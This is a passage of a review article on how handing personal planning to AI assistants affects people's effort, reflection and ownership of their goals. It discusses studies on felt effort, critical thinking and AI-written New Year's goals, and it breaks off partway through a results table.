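# Cognitive Offloading to AI Assistants: How Delegated Planning Affects the Thought People Put into Their Own Goals

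## What it means to hand planning to an AI assistant

Cognitive offloading is the use of physical action to change the "information processing requirements" of a task so that it takes less mental work. This standard definition comes from *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. Their first examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated image and programming a phone to give a reminder of an appointment. People also offload arithmetic, navigation and problem solving, as *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* points out, and some philosophers count external aids as part of an "extended mind".

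People now also offload planning by asking AI assistants to propose goals, word them and break them into steps. These assistants are chatbots and agents that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. It is an open question whether people who plan this way think less about what they want or only think about different parts of it. It is also unclear how much this affects their commitment to the goal, their ability to plan without help and their control over their own lives.

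### From notebooks to language models

Someone who writes a shopping list in a notebook no longer has to remember it, but the list contains only what that person put there. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the person still decides which numbers to multiply and why. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, place the calculator among tools that do a minor, routine part of a larger task, and satellite navigation among tools that do most or all of it. The driver still has to supply the address, but the device works out the route and corrects it after a wrong turn.

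A language model can take a request on almost any subject, and its answer can contain a goal, reasons for the goal, a sequence of steps and a guess at how long they will take. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative systems take over the composing as well. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner calls this outsourcing, and would reserve the word "offloading" for cases in which the person still does the thinking. Risko told the journalist Tharin Pillay, in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (2026), that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours."

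Gilbert, his co-author, doubts that the novelty will do much damage. He told Pillay that people had similar fears about Google and television, and that anyone who thinks this time is different needs a really good argument. He has a point, because satellite navigation already computes plans, so tools don't divide neatly into old ones that store information and new ones that reason. AI assistants are new mostly in their range, since one tool now covers nearly every kind of planning, including choosing a goal as well as working out how to reach it.

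### Reliance, automation and deskilling

A nurse who wants to change career might ask an assistant whether a certain course leads to a recognized qualification. If she believes the answer, she is relying on advice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance as the extent to which users adopt AI output in their own judgment, and much of the research on it concerns what people should do with advice that may be wrong. Offloading raises a separate worry, that people can end up doing less of the thinking even when the advice is correct. A more accurate assistant would be safer for the nurse to trust, but its accuracy would not make up for any thinking she had skipped.

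Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave introduced the related term cognitive surrender. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, distinguishes it from offloading, in which a person delegates a discrete task and continues to reason. A person who surrenders adopts the output with minimal scrutiny. Risko and Gilbert's definition of offloading is broad enough to cover both. It is the better starting point because defining offloading as something that keeps people reasoning would rule out asking whether it does.

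Automation means that a machine carries out a task, or a stage of one, that a person would otherwise do. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) argue that delegating an entire task to an AI agent differs from taking its advice, because the agent may both make the plan and carry it out. An agent that fills in the nurse's application forms has automated that job, but it may save her little mental work if she has to check every form. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) connects users' shift from producing things to evaluating them with the "ironies of automation", a phrase from the study of people working with machines.

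Offloading can, over time, lead to deskilling, which means losing a skill or never acquiring it for lack of practice. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills that people learn and maintain through practice, such as arithmetic or flying an airplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect a skill to decline if people offload it entirely, but think the basic abilities may be more resilient. It is not obvious where planning one's own life fits. It resembles a skill in that people get better at it, but hardly anyone plans a career change often enough to have much skill to lose.

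Deciding whether to offload involves metacognition, which is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including judging what one knows and when to seek help. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* reports four experiments in which people learned word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. They saved the hardest pairs, and their confidence in their memory predicted when they used the saved copies. This is sensible if their confidence is accurate. According to the key points of Risko and Gilbert's review, as Neuroscience News printed them in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, it may not be, and people who misjudge their abilities may offload at the wrong times. Florean (2024), in *Cognitive Offloading in Route Planning*, cites evidence that people offload more than they need to, and that those with less confidence in their own performance are more willing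 to offload. The nurse may turn to an assistant because she thinks she is a poor planner. If she had underrated her memory, a test would soon show it, but she may wait years to find out whether she can plan a career well, if she ever does.

### The parts of planning

Offloading research has mostly dealt with perception and memory and has "almost completely neglected" planning (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026, *Get the unbalance right*). Planning consists of choosing a goal, stating it precisely (goal specification), breaking it into steps that a person can do one at a time (task decomposition), generating options and checking progress. Goal specification means saying what outcome one wants, for whom, within what limits, and what would count as success. Options can be for the goal itself, such as different occupations, or for the means of reaching it, such as an evening course or an apprenticeship.

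The nurse could ask the assistant for help in at least three ways. She might have already decided to become a health data analyst within two years, without taking out a loan or giving up weekends with her children, and ask only for monthly steps. She might know that she wants to leave the wards, and roughly what matters to her, and ask for ten occupations that would use her training, intending to choose one and plan the move herself. Or she might say that she is unhappy at work, ask what she should do instead, and request a complete plan with a weekly check on her progress.

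| Part of planning | She asks for steps | She asks for options | She asks for a complete plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Nurse | Nurse, from the assistant's list | Assistant proposes, nurse accepts or refuses |
| Stating it precisely | Nurse | Nurse | Assistant |
| Breaking it into steps | Assistant | Nurse | Assistant |
| Generating options | Nurse | Assistant | Assistant |
| Checking progress | Nurse | Nurse | Assistant, every week |

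The distinctions are less clear in practice than in the table. When the assistant lists ten occupations, the nurse still makes the choice, but she may never consider an occupation that isn't on the list. A request for steps can also hand over decisions about the goal itself. If she forgot to say whether she could live on half pay for six months, the assistant's schedule will assume an answer, and she may adopt or drop a limit on her goal without noticing that there was anything to decide.

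Each part can also be handed over to a greater or lesser degree. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a math problem, who might have the AI submit the answer, read its solution before using it, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a suggestion about how to start. Older research on help-seeking, which Maier and colleagues take up, similarly distinguishes asking for enough help to carry on alone from asking someone else to do the job. The nurse who asks what people usually forget when they set a career goal still sets the goal herself. We therefore learn very little from being told that "she used AI to plan." *What the submission does not show*, a 2026 study of students' mathematical work with language models, recommends describing offloading part by part, largely for this reason.

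Even a pen can change the kind of thinking that planning involves. In an earlier study that Florean and colleagues describe, people looked for the shortest route between places on a map while following rules about the order of visits. Some had a pen and marked the places and constraints on the map as they planned, which made the task largely visual. The others had to build the route piece by piece and hold the pieces in working memory. The pen improved the routes only on the difficult maps, where success correlated with visual search skill for people who had a pen and with spatial working memory for those who didn't. Both groups were planning, but they were doing different mental tasks, and a measure of how hard they worked would not have shown this difference.

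### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI assistants and planning can take the form of an argument:

1. People hand planning over to AI assistants.
2. When they do, they put less thought into the goal.
3. The effort they save does not return to the same goal in some other form.
4. The missing thought was doing useful work.

If all this is true, people who delegate their planning lose something they would have kept by planning for themselves. The conclusion depends on every premise. A premise can be true of one part of planning and false of another, so the argument might hold for the nurse who asks for a complete plan but not for the nurse who asks for monthly steps.

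Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of some 639,000 conversations with the company's assistant asked what the user personally should do. Of these, 26%, or nearly ten thousand, were about work and careers. Asking for a perspective is less than handing over a plan, however. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (Wang and Liu, 2025) looked at planning more directly by having 14 people use ChatGPT to plan long-term matters, such as a fitness routine or a start in filmmaking. Of the 89 resulting prompts, sorted by main function, 11 asked outright for a plan, 24 asked for more detail, nine for a revision and six for ideas. None of the categories covers asking the assistant to choose the goal, but the study was unlikely to capture such requests because researcher and participant agreed on a topic before the first prompt, and 29 of the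 prompts used templates the researchers had supplied.

People's stated preferences are also mixed. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about imagined AI agents across 45 tasks. Among answers from people open to some AI involvement, 66% included a request for help or collaboration and 48% included a request for the AI to do the task or produce the result; one answer could include both. Meanwhile, developers are building for fuller delegation. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) surveys assistants that turn a user's high-level goal into a sequence of actions without repeated input. The premise that people hand planning to AI currently seems safe for steps and ideas, but much less certain for the choice of goals. It would be in serious doubt if records of real use showed that people mostly arrive with their goals and steps worked out and want only facts or better wording.

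To test the idea that people who hand over planning think less about the goal, researchers can compare people who plan with an assistant to similar people who plan without one. Ratings or behavior might show that the assisted group weighs fewer considerations about what it wants or puts in less mental effort. Time is a poor measure, because an assistant saves typing and searching as well as thinking. The idea would be wrong if the two groups thought equally hard about the goal, or if the assisted group thought harder. The assisted group might think harder because a poor plan can make people notice what they care about. One of Wang and Liu's participants, for example, read a plan for a trip to Japan, told ChatGPT it was too general, and told it to ask more detailed questions.

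People who save effort by delegating a plan may or may not put that effort back into the goal. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* explains that putting information into an external store frees the working memory that would otherwise hold it, and supporters of calculators in schools hoped that pupils would spend the freed attention on harder problems. The nurse who did not have to draw up a timetable might use the evening to ring a friend who has already left nursing, or to ask herself whether the money matters as much as she has been assuming, or she might watch television. To test the premise, a study would have to follow the goal as a whole. A fall in total thought about the goal would support the premise, while finding that the effort had shifted to comparing options, checking the plan against real constraints or revising the goal would undermine it. Observing one session with the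 assistant cannot settle the question, because people do much of their thinking about a career outside such sessions.

Last, the thinking that people skip must have been worth doing. The neuropsychologist Umberto León Domínguez has warned that planning is among the abilities people develop only by taking part, and Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes the fear that users who let a computer produce complete plans miss that practice. Research on earlier kinds of offloading supports this fear less than one might expect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which offloading improved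 immediate performance but hurt performance on a later surprise memory test. This harm almost disappeared when people had to offload but knew that a test was coming. Some of the harm from offloading may therefore depend on whether people know what they will need to retain.

Whether the thinking is useful also depends on whose goal it is meant to serve. *What the submission does not show* argues that a student who sets out to understand one idea, does so, and lets the model write up the solution may have met her own goal but not her teacher's. Nobody assigned the nurse her career change, so usefulness has to be judged by her own standard. Evidence for the premise would show that people who skipped the thinking later gave up sooner, felt less that the goal was their own, planned worse once they no longer had the assistant, or on reflection did not endorse what they were pursuing. Researchers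 would also have to separate the quality of the plans from the thought behind them, because an assistant's plan may be better than the nurse's own, and a good plan could hide what she lost by not making it herself. If people who skipped the thinking did just as well on all these measures, with plans of equal quality, then the thinking did not help and they were right to hand it over.

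## Whether users think less or think about other things

The reduction hypothesis is that people who delegate planning to an AI assistant put less mental effort into the whole task, including thinking about their goal. The relocation hypothesis is that they spend the effort they save on the parts they still do themselves. Mental effort here means the attention and working memory a person puts into a task, not the time it takes.

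Both hypotheses can be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that the nurse would spend 100 units of effort planning her career change by herself and 50 with an assistant, and that she could divide those 50 in different ways.

| Illustrative units of effort | Alone | With assistant, mostly checking | With assistant, a mixture | With assistant, mostly on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and stating the goal | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
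| Generating options | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the goal into steps | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Writing prompts | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking the plan | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share spent on the goal | 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

If she mostly checks the plan, she puts 10 more units into checking than she would have alone, so some effort has relocated, but her thought about the goal itself drops from 20 units to 5. If she mostly works on the goal, she gives it 25 units, more than she would have managed while also drawing up the timetable. The mixture is the case most likely to mislead a researcher, because the goal's share of her effort rises from 20% to 30%, which looks like relocation, even though she has thought about the goal less than she would have alone.

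Hardly any research could distinguish users thinking less from users thinking about other things. There is fairly good evidence that AI makes short tasks feel easier, and some evidence that workers shift effort into checking its output. There is very little evidence about how much thought people give to their goals, mostly because researchers choose the goals in experiments.

### Felt effort and time

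The simplest way to measure mental effort is to ask people about it. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published a questionnaire for this, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in 1988. In a five-question version, people rate how mentally demanding a task was, how hurried they felt, how successful they felt, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, discouraged and stressed they were. Researchers often average the answers into one score. Self-reports are useful because effort is partly an experience. But the average mixes thinking with stress and time pressure, so a calmer person can score lower without having thought any less, and none of the questions cover what the person was thinking about.

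Measuring time with a hidden timer doesn't rely on anyone's memory or self-knowledge, but it treats a minute spent struggling with a hard choice the same as a minute spent pasting text into a box.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long 24 small tasks would take, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarizing an article. Another 836 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were about right, but people using the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, they were no faster than people working alone, although the chatbot saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The speedup illusion is this overestimate of how much time AI saves. People expected a much smaller speedup from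 the help of a highly intelligent stranger.

People with the chatbot still reported less effort, scoring 0.61 points lower on the seven-point NASA-TLX scale. Time and reported effort were only weakly correlated, at 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which reports three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 people. In the second study, 600 people made predictions and 1,001 did the tasks, again randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot.

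| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (seven-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort (seven-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

In this paper, an efficiency-gain illusion is a predicted saving that exceeds the actual one. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough that it could be due to chance, and on the easy versions of the tasks people were about ten seconds slower with AI. People misjudge the time saved because they underestimate how long it takes to work with a chatbot, and they misjudge the effort saved because they expect working alone to be harder than it is. Naming medalists is very different from planning a career, but if people also overestimate the effort of planning alone, the nurse may hand over the question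 of what she wants partly because she expects answering it herself to be harder than it would be.

Tasks can take as long with a chatbot as without one and still feel easier, and much of the reason seems to be that people fill the time with lighter work. On average, they spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds reading and using the answer, and 41% of the prompts were copied word for word from the instructions. In the speedup paper, Yu and colleagues found that copying the instructions lowered felt effort by a further 0.14 points but did not save a significant amount of time. GPT-4o is now an old model, but it took only about three seconds to produce an answer, so a newer model would not speed up tasks like these much unless it also needed less prompting.

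The work was sometimes heavier with AI. One task asked people to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example, and the chatbot's answers tended to be long and hard to follow. People with AI expected to save more than two minutes but took nearly two minutes longer than people without it.

The drop in felt effort also appeared only when participants were randomly assigned to use AI or work without it. In the other two studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99 in one of them). People probably turned to the chatbot when a task already felt hard, in which case the randomized comparison is the better guide to how AI affects effort. Given the choice, people used AI on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. Starting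 with AI also made people more likely to keep using it. Participants whom Yu and colleagues required to use the chatbot for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone.

This is decent evidence that people put less effort into a task when they have help. But it isn't evidence against the idea that they put the effort they save into thinking about other things, because the experiments gave them no opportunity to do so. The researchers had set the goal, and each task ended when the participant submitted an answer, so someone who saved effort on a thank-you message for a birthday guest had no reason to think about the message's purpose instead.

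### Checking, evaluating and reflecting

The best support for the idea that users shift their thinking to other things comes from people describing their own jobs. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week and supplied 936 usable examples of tasks. For each, they said whether they had thought critically, and whether various kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to judging quality, had taken more or less effort than without AI. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples and less effort overall. Workers with more confidence in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to.

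In their written answers, workers described spending less effort on finding information and producing text, and more on verifying the AI's output and fitting it to their needs. Of the 319 workers, 125 mentioned checking output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. Thirty described critical thinking as writing or revising a prompt, and only six described it as working out their goal before using the tool.

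These answers put the typical worker in the "mostly checking" column of the budget, but there are reasons not to take them entirely at face value. Lee and colleagues introduced participants to critical thinking with examples that included checking the tone of an email, the accuracy of code and possible bias in data insights, and people who have just read about checking tend to write about it. Many employees also get their goals from someone else. And some thought about goals may have been counted in the other categories. One teacher asked for a picture about hand washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers, and changed her prompt. The researchers filed this under prompts, but she had also learned something about what she wanted.

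Self-report has a more general weakness here, because people can't easily observe their own thinking. That is why the survey asked about actions that would be signs of it. The workers also had to compare each task with an unaided version they had not just done. If they remember unaided work as harder than it was, just as Yu's participants expected it to be harder than it was, they will have overstated how much effort AI saves them. The link with confidence could also run in either direction. Trusting the AI may lead people to check less, but people who seldom check will also miss mistakes that would have reduced their trust.

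By contrast, *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) found less checking among students who used AI. Fan and colleagues randomly gave undergraduates different kinds of support with an essay. The group with ChatGPT showed fewer metacognitive processes, such as evaluating their work and orienting themselves to the task, than two groups with other support. The metacognitive processes they did show were closely tied to their exchanges with the chatbot. The researchers use "metacognitive laziness" to mean depending on AI, offloading the monitoring of one's own thinking to it, and failing to apply that monitoring to the task.

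Lee's workers describe more checking, while Fan's students did less. The workers may have overstated how much they checked. Or the difference may be real, because the workers had more at stake and often knew the subject well enough to tell good output from bad. A client or manager would see their results. If so, people shift effort into checking when they expect to answer for the outcome and are able to judge it. The nurse will have to live with her plan, but she may not know enough to judge whether its account of the job market for data analysts is right.

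"Laziness" is also a loaded word for what the students did. A student who asks ChatGPT whether a paragraph meets the marking criteria has delegated some evaluation, and whether that was lazy depends on what she does with the reply. Fan and colleagues think learners should shift work to AI and take it back as their skills develop, and that learners need help learning how to do this. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) adds the concern that people who delegate planning, monitoring and evaluating take a smaller part in the task, may feel less in control of it, and may therefore enjoy it less for its own sake. This is more an inference from a theory of motivation than a finding, though it fits a study the paper cites in which undergraduates who often used chatbots to learn their subject reported less autonomy in their learning.

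Surveys can cover habits that a single experiment can't observe. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in generative AI, their routine use of it for coursework, and how much they reflected, sought to understand and thought critically. Students one standard deviation above average in routine use scored an estimated 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and experience with AI did not protect them from the lower scores.

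The gap in reflection is large, but Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed students at a single point in time and say they can report only associations. Students who never much liked reflecting may have used AI more because it spared them the trouble. The researchers describe the need for understanding as a stable difference between people, and a stable trait is more plausibly a cause of AI use than a result of it. All the questions concerned coursework, so a student who used the time she saved on problem sets to think hard about whether she wanted to be an engineer would still have scored low on reflection.

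### Memory and brain recordings

People should remember more of what they have thought about, so researchers use recall tests to gauge thought. An advantage of these tests is that participants can't overstate how much they thought. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, an experiment on AI-assisted writing, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked people three days after the writing task what their essays had been about. They accepted any correct identification of the topic, while other researchers ask for exact sentences. Poor recall doesn't always mean shallow thought, however. People who expect to have the text at hand have little reason to memorize it, and in experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, warning participants about a test removed most of the harm that offloading did to memory.

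Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp while a person works, so it doesn't rely on the person's memory or self-knowledge. Researchers can use these recordings to compute connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at two electrodes are statistically coupled. They can't tell from connectivity what the person is thinking about, and they have to interpret how much effort a given pattern represents.

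The best-known study to combine these methods is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of 18 people wrote essays over three sessions, one group with a language model, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker with the search engine and weakest with the language model. People who used the language model also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In the fourth session, those who gave up the model still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* concludes that users of language models may build up a "cognitive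 debt".

In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object first to its size. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants, and some of the comparisons between essay topics used two to four essays per group. They also could not tell from the report how the researchers had corrected for running so many statistical tests, up to 1,000 of one kind alone. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. The report is also inconsistent. In one place, the people who switched from the language model to no tools quote more accurately than those who switched the other way, and in another place they quote less accurately.

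Stanković and colleagues' remaining objections bear more directly on whether people thought less. The original researchers counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. When Stanković and colleagues counted connections in the beta band, they found more in the language-model group than in the group without tools, contrary to the overall pattern. Lower connectivity can also come from a change of strategy, a shift of attention or a lack of motivation. Writing a prompt, reading a draft and deciding what to keep differs from composing sentences, so one would expect brain activity to differ even if both were equally hard.

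Participants' trouble quoting their essays is easier to believe, and also easier to explain, because people remember less of a sentence they didn't compose. The search-engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that every step toward external help adds to the debt. Someone can also forget an essay's wording but remember its argument exactly. According to Stanković and colleagues, the researchers asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. Those answers would have been more useful here than the brain recordings, because understanding one's own argument is much closer to understanding one's own goal than remembering phrasing is.

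The study therefore provides some evidence that people put less effort into writing a text when a model writes it for them, which is unsurprising. It does not show whether they also put less effort into deciding what to argue.

### Who shapes the goal in real conversations

Logs of conversations with an assistant give more direct evidence about people's goals than any of these measures, because people have to tell the assistant something about what they want. Researchers can code the prompts, or sort them by what each one does, such as stating an aim or setting a limit. Kewenig and colleagues, for example, coded prompts for how clearly they set out the goal and the parts of the task. A log records what a person typed and when, but it doesn't record what she thought and left out. A vague prompt may come from someone who hasn't thought about her goal or from someone who knows it so well that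 she forgets to explain it.

Kewenig and colleagues also write that models supply 11 to 26% of the "goal-shaping" contributions in real conversations, and they take this to show that users overestimate their own contribution. The figure comes from *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 638 conversations that users of five chat platforms had shared publicly. Most were about writing or programming, and 76 were about planning.

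Kim's group treats a goal as a desired outcome, such as a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, plus a set of requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. A pipeline built on language models finds the requirements in a conversation and traces each one to the messages that introduced or influenced it. It also separates shaping (proposing goals, ideas or requirements) from executing (producing the output). People who checked a sample of the pipeline's judgments by hand found it more than 90% accurate. Users did 75 to 89% of the shaping, and models did 96 to 99% of the executing.

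The overall share doesn't show that models contributed much more to specific requirements than to the main outcome, which they rarely shaped. In planning conversations, they introduced about 38% of the requirements. The nurse might decide by herself to leave the wards but get from the assistant the assumption that she will study in the evenings, or that she should finish within a year. These are small decisions about her life that she may barely notice accepting.

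There is also some evidence here that assistants prompt people to think about their goals. Users kept adding requirements during the conversations, often in response to something the model had done. In a small sample of requirements that users had created under the model's influence, 60% came from seeing what else a draft or other piece of the model's work needed. The teacher's request for soap dispensers arose this way. Thought seems to be relocating toward the goal, since people who delegate the first draft work out what they want by reacting to it. But nobody knows whether the same users would have thought of these requirements, or better ones, if they had made the draft themselves.

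Kewenig and colleagues say that users overestimate their own part in shaping the goal, but the 638 logs can't show whether this is true because they don't record what users believed. In a separate study by Kim and colleagues, ten people planned a trip with a language model, rated their own and the model's contributions on a five-point scale, and rated them again after seeing an analysis of the conversation. Their ratings of how much of the execution they had done themselves fell by 1.8 points. Their ratings of their own goal-shaping rose by 0.2 points on average, and their ratings of the model's goal-shaping fell by 0.4.

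On average, participants had overestimated their part in doing the work but not their part in setting the goal. These averages hide sizable changes in both directions, and some participants were surprised at how much the model had decided. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study had only ten participants, and they may have adjusted their ratings toward the numbers the tool displayed, so neither conclusion is secure.

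Counting contributions also doesn't measure how much users think. A user who quickly lists five requirements gets more credit in this analysis than one who spends an hour settling on a single requirement that matters. Like the bottom row of the budget, the 11 to 26% is a share of an unknown total, and there is no figure for people planning alone to compare it with. It suggests that people have mostly kept control of the main goal in their conversations with chatbots, but it doesn't show how hard they thought about it.

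### Where the saved time goes

Kewenig and colleagues also cite a field experiment that bears on relocation, in which knowledge workers saved time without any detectable change in their mix of tasks. The experiment, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. A random half were offered Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Those who used it in at least half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a saving of 31%. Averaged over everyone offered Copilot, including those who hardly used it, the saving was 1.3 hours a week.

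It isn't clear what workers did with the time instead. Regular users spent about as long in meetings as before, and the increases in their time in Word and in the number of documents they wrote were too small to distinguish from chance. Dillon and colleagues concluded that workers had not changed the kind of work they did or taken on new responsibilities. They suggest that larger changes would take time and organization-wide effort, since the results were much the same for workers who had more close colleagues with the tool. The experiment also took place in 2023 and 2024, when Copilot was new to all the participants.

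This doesn't rule out relocation, because the researchers had only automatic records of which programs people used and for how long, not the content of the work. Someone who used to write a report from scratch and now instructs the assistant and critiques its draft may log the same hour in Word, even if their thinking during that hour has changed completely.

Some of the time may have gone into long uninterrupted blocks. Regular users gained about four hours a week in such blocks by bunching their email together. They don't seem to have neglected their correspondence, since a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster. It also suggests that people might respond to more effective meetings by moving extra work into them, such as brainstorming. People could have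 used the four hours to rethink what a project is for or to clear a backlog of expense claims, and the two would look much the same in Microsoft's data.

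## What happens when the assistant writes a person's goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, studied goals for people's own lives instead of tasks that researchers had set, which is closer to the nurse's situation. They had a language model write personal goals for some of their 470 American participants and asked the rest to write their own. The model's goals were much better by the usual standards for a well-formed goal. But the people who received them felt less committed to their goals than those who wrote their own, and two weeks later they reported having done less about them.

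### Ownership, autonomy and fit

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not it legally is. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2003) argue in *The State of Psychological Ownership* that people can feel this about immaterial things as well as physical objects. They trace the feeling to people's wish to have an effect on the world, their sense of who they are and their need for a place to dwell. In their theory, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it and getting to know it intimately.

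A nurse who works out over several weeks that she wants to be a health data analyst controls what the goal is, puts her evenings into it, and finds out why teaching and management don't appeal to her. If an assistant gives her the same goal in ten seconds, she gets it without those weeks of thought. She might still come to feel that the goal is hers, since she could change it later and would get to know it by pursuing it. The theory gives a reason to expect that she will feel little ownership at first, but not that this will last.

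Ownership is easy to confuse with autonomous motivation, a concept from self-determination theory in psychology. People are autonomously motivated when they do something because they enjoy or value it, rather than for a reward, under pressure or out of guilt. Self-concordance is a narrower concept, the fit between a goal and a person's lasting interests and values. A goal could fit the nurse perfectly and still feel like someone else's suggestion. She could also write a goal herself, feel that it was entirely hers, and pursue it mainly to avoid feeling guilty.

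In self-determination theory, people can adopt a goal from a parent, a teacher or a chatbot and come to endorse it, a process psychologists call internalization. Experiments are needed to test whether, and how quickly, people internalize goals from an AI assistant.

### Why a better-formed goal should help

The case for letting an assistant write the goal rests on goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed. In this theory, clear and demanding goals improve performance because they direct people's attention, make them try harder and for longer, and lead them to look for better strategies. Many people check such goals against the SMART criteria, which George Doran proposed to managers in 1981: specific, measurable, assignable, realistic and time-related. Later versions usually replace "assignable" and "realistic" with "achievable" and "relevant".

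Suppose the nurse's goal is to "get off the wards". An assistant could turn this into a plan to finish an introductory course in health data analysis by 30 June, studying on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, and then apply for three analyst jobs. She would then know what to do on Tuesday and, by July, whether she had finished the course. Language models are good at this kind of rewriting. But the SMART checklist covers only the form of a goal, so a goal can meet every criterion and still be one she doesn't want.

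In *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, Locke, Shaw and Latham reviewed studies going back to 1969 and noted that researchers had typically assigned the goals. This casts doubt on Chi and colleagues' argument that classical goal-setting theory implicitly assumed that people set their own goals. In *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, Latham, Steele and Saari even compared assigned goals with goals that people had helped to set. People who had helped to set their goals performed no better than people with assigned goals of equal difficulty, and people with hard assigned goals outperformed people who had helped to set easier ones.

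A good goal from an AI may not work as well as a good goal from a manager. Locke and colleagues listed conditions under which assigned goals help, including feedback on progress, a supportive manager or experimenter, and real acceptance of the goal. An employee who gets a sales target has usually accepted that setting targets is part of her manager's job, but nobody has that kind of standing to tell the nurse what to do with her life. If people don't accept the goals an AI writes for them, goal-setting theory predicts that those goals will do little good.

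### The experiment and its results

All the participants said they hadn't yet made a New Year's resolution for 2026. They began by writing at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. Chi and colleagues then randomly split them into two groups. One group read a paragraph about SMART goals and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long, about any area of life. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used each person's reflection to write three first-person SMART goals of the same length. These participants retyped the goals word for word so that both groups would do a similar amount of typing.

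Another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all 1,410 goals against the SMART criteria. Four human raters separately scored 90 of the goals. Their scores correlated strongly with Gemini's (0.86) and showed an even wider gap in favor of GPT-5.2. The participants then rated each goal and said how much the three goals felt like their own.

| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals | Effect size (d) |
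|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in reaching the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

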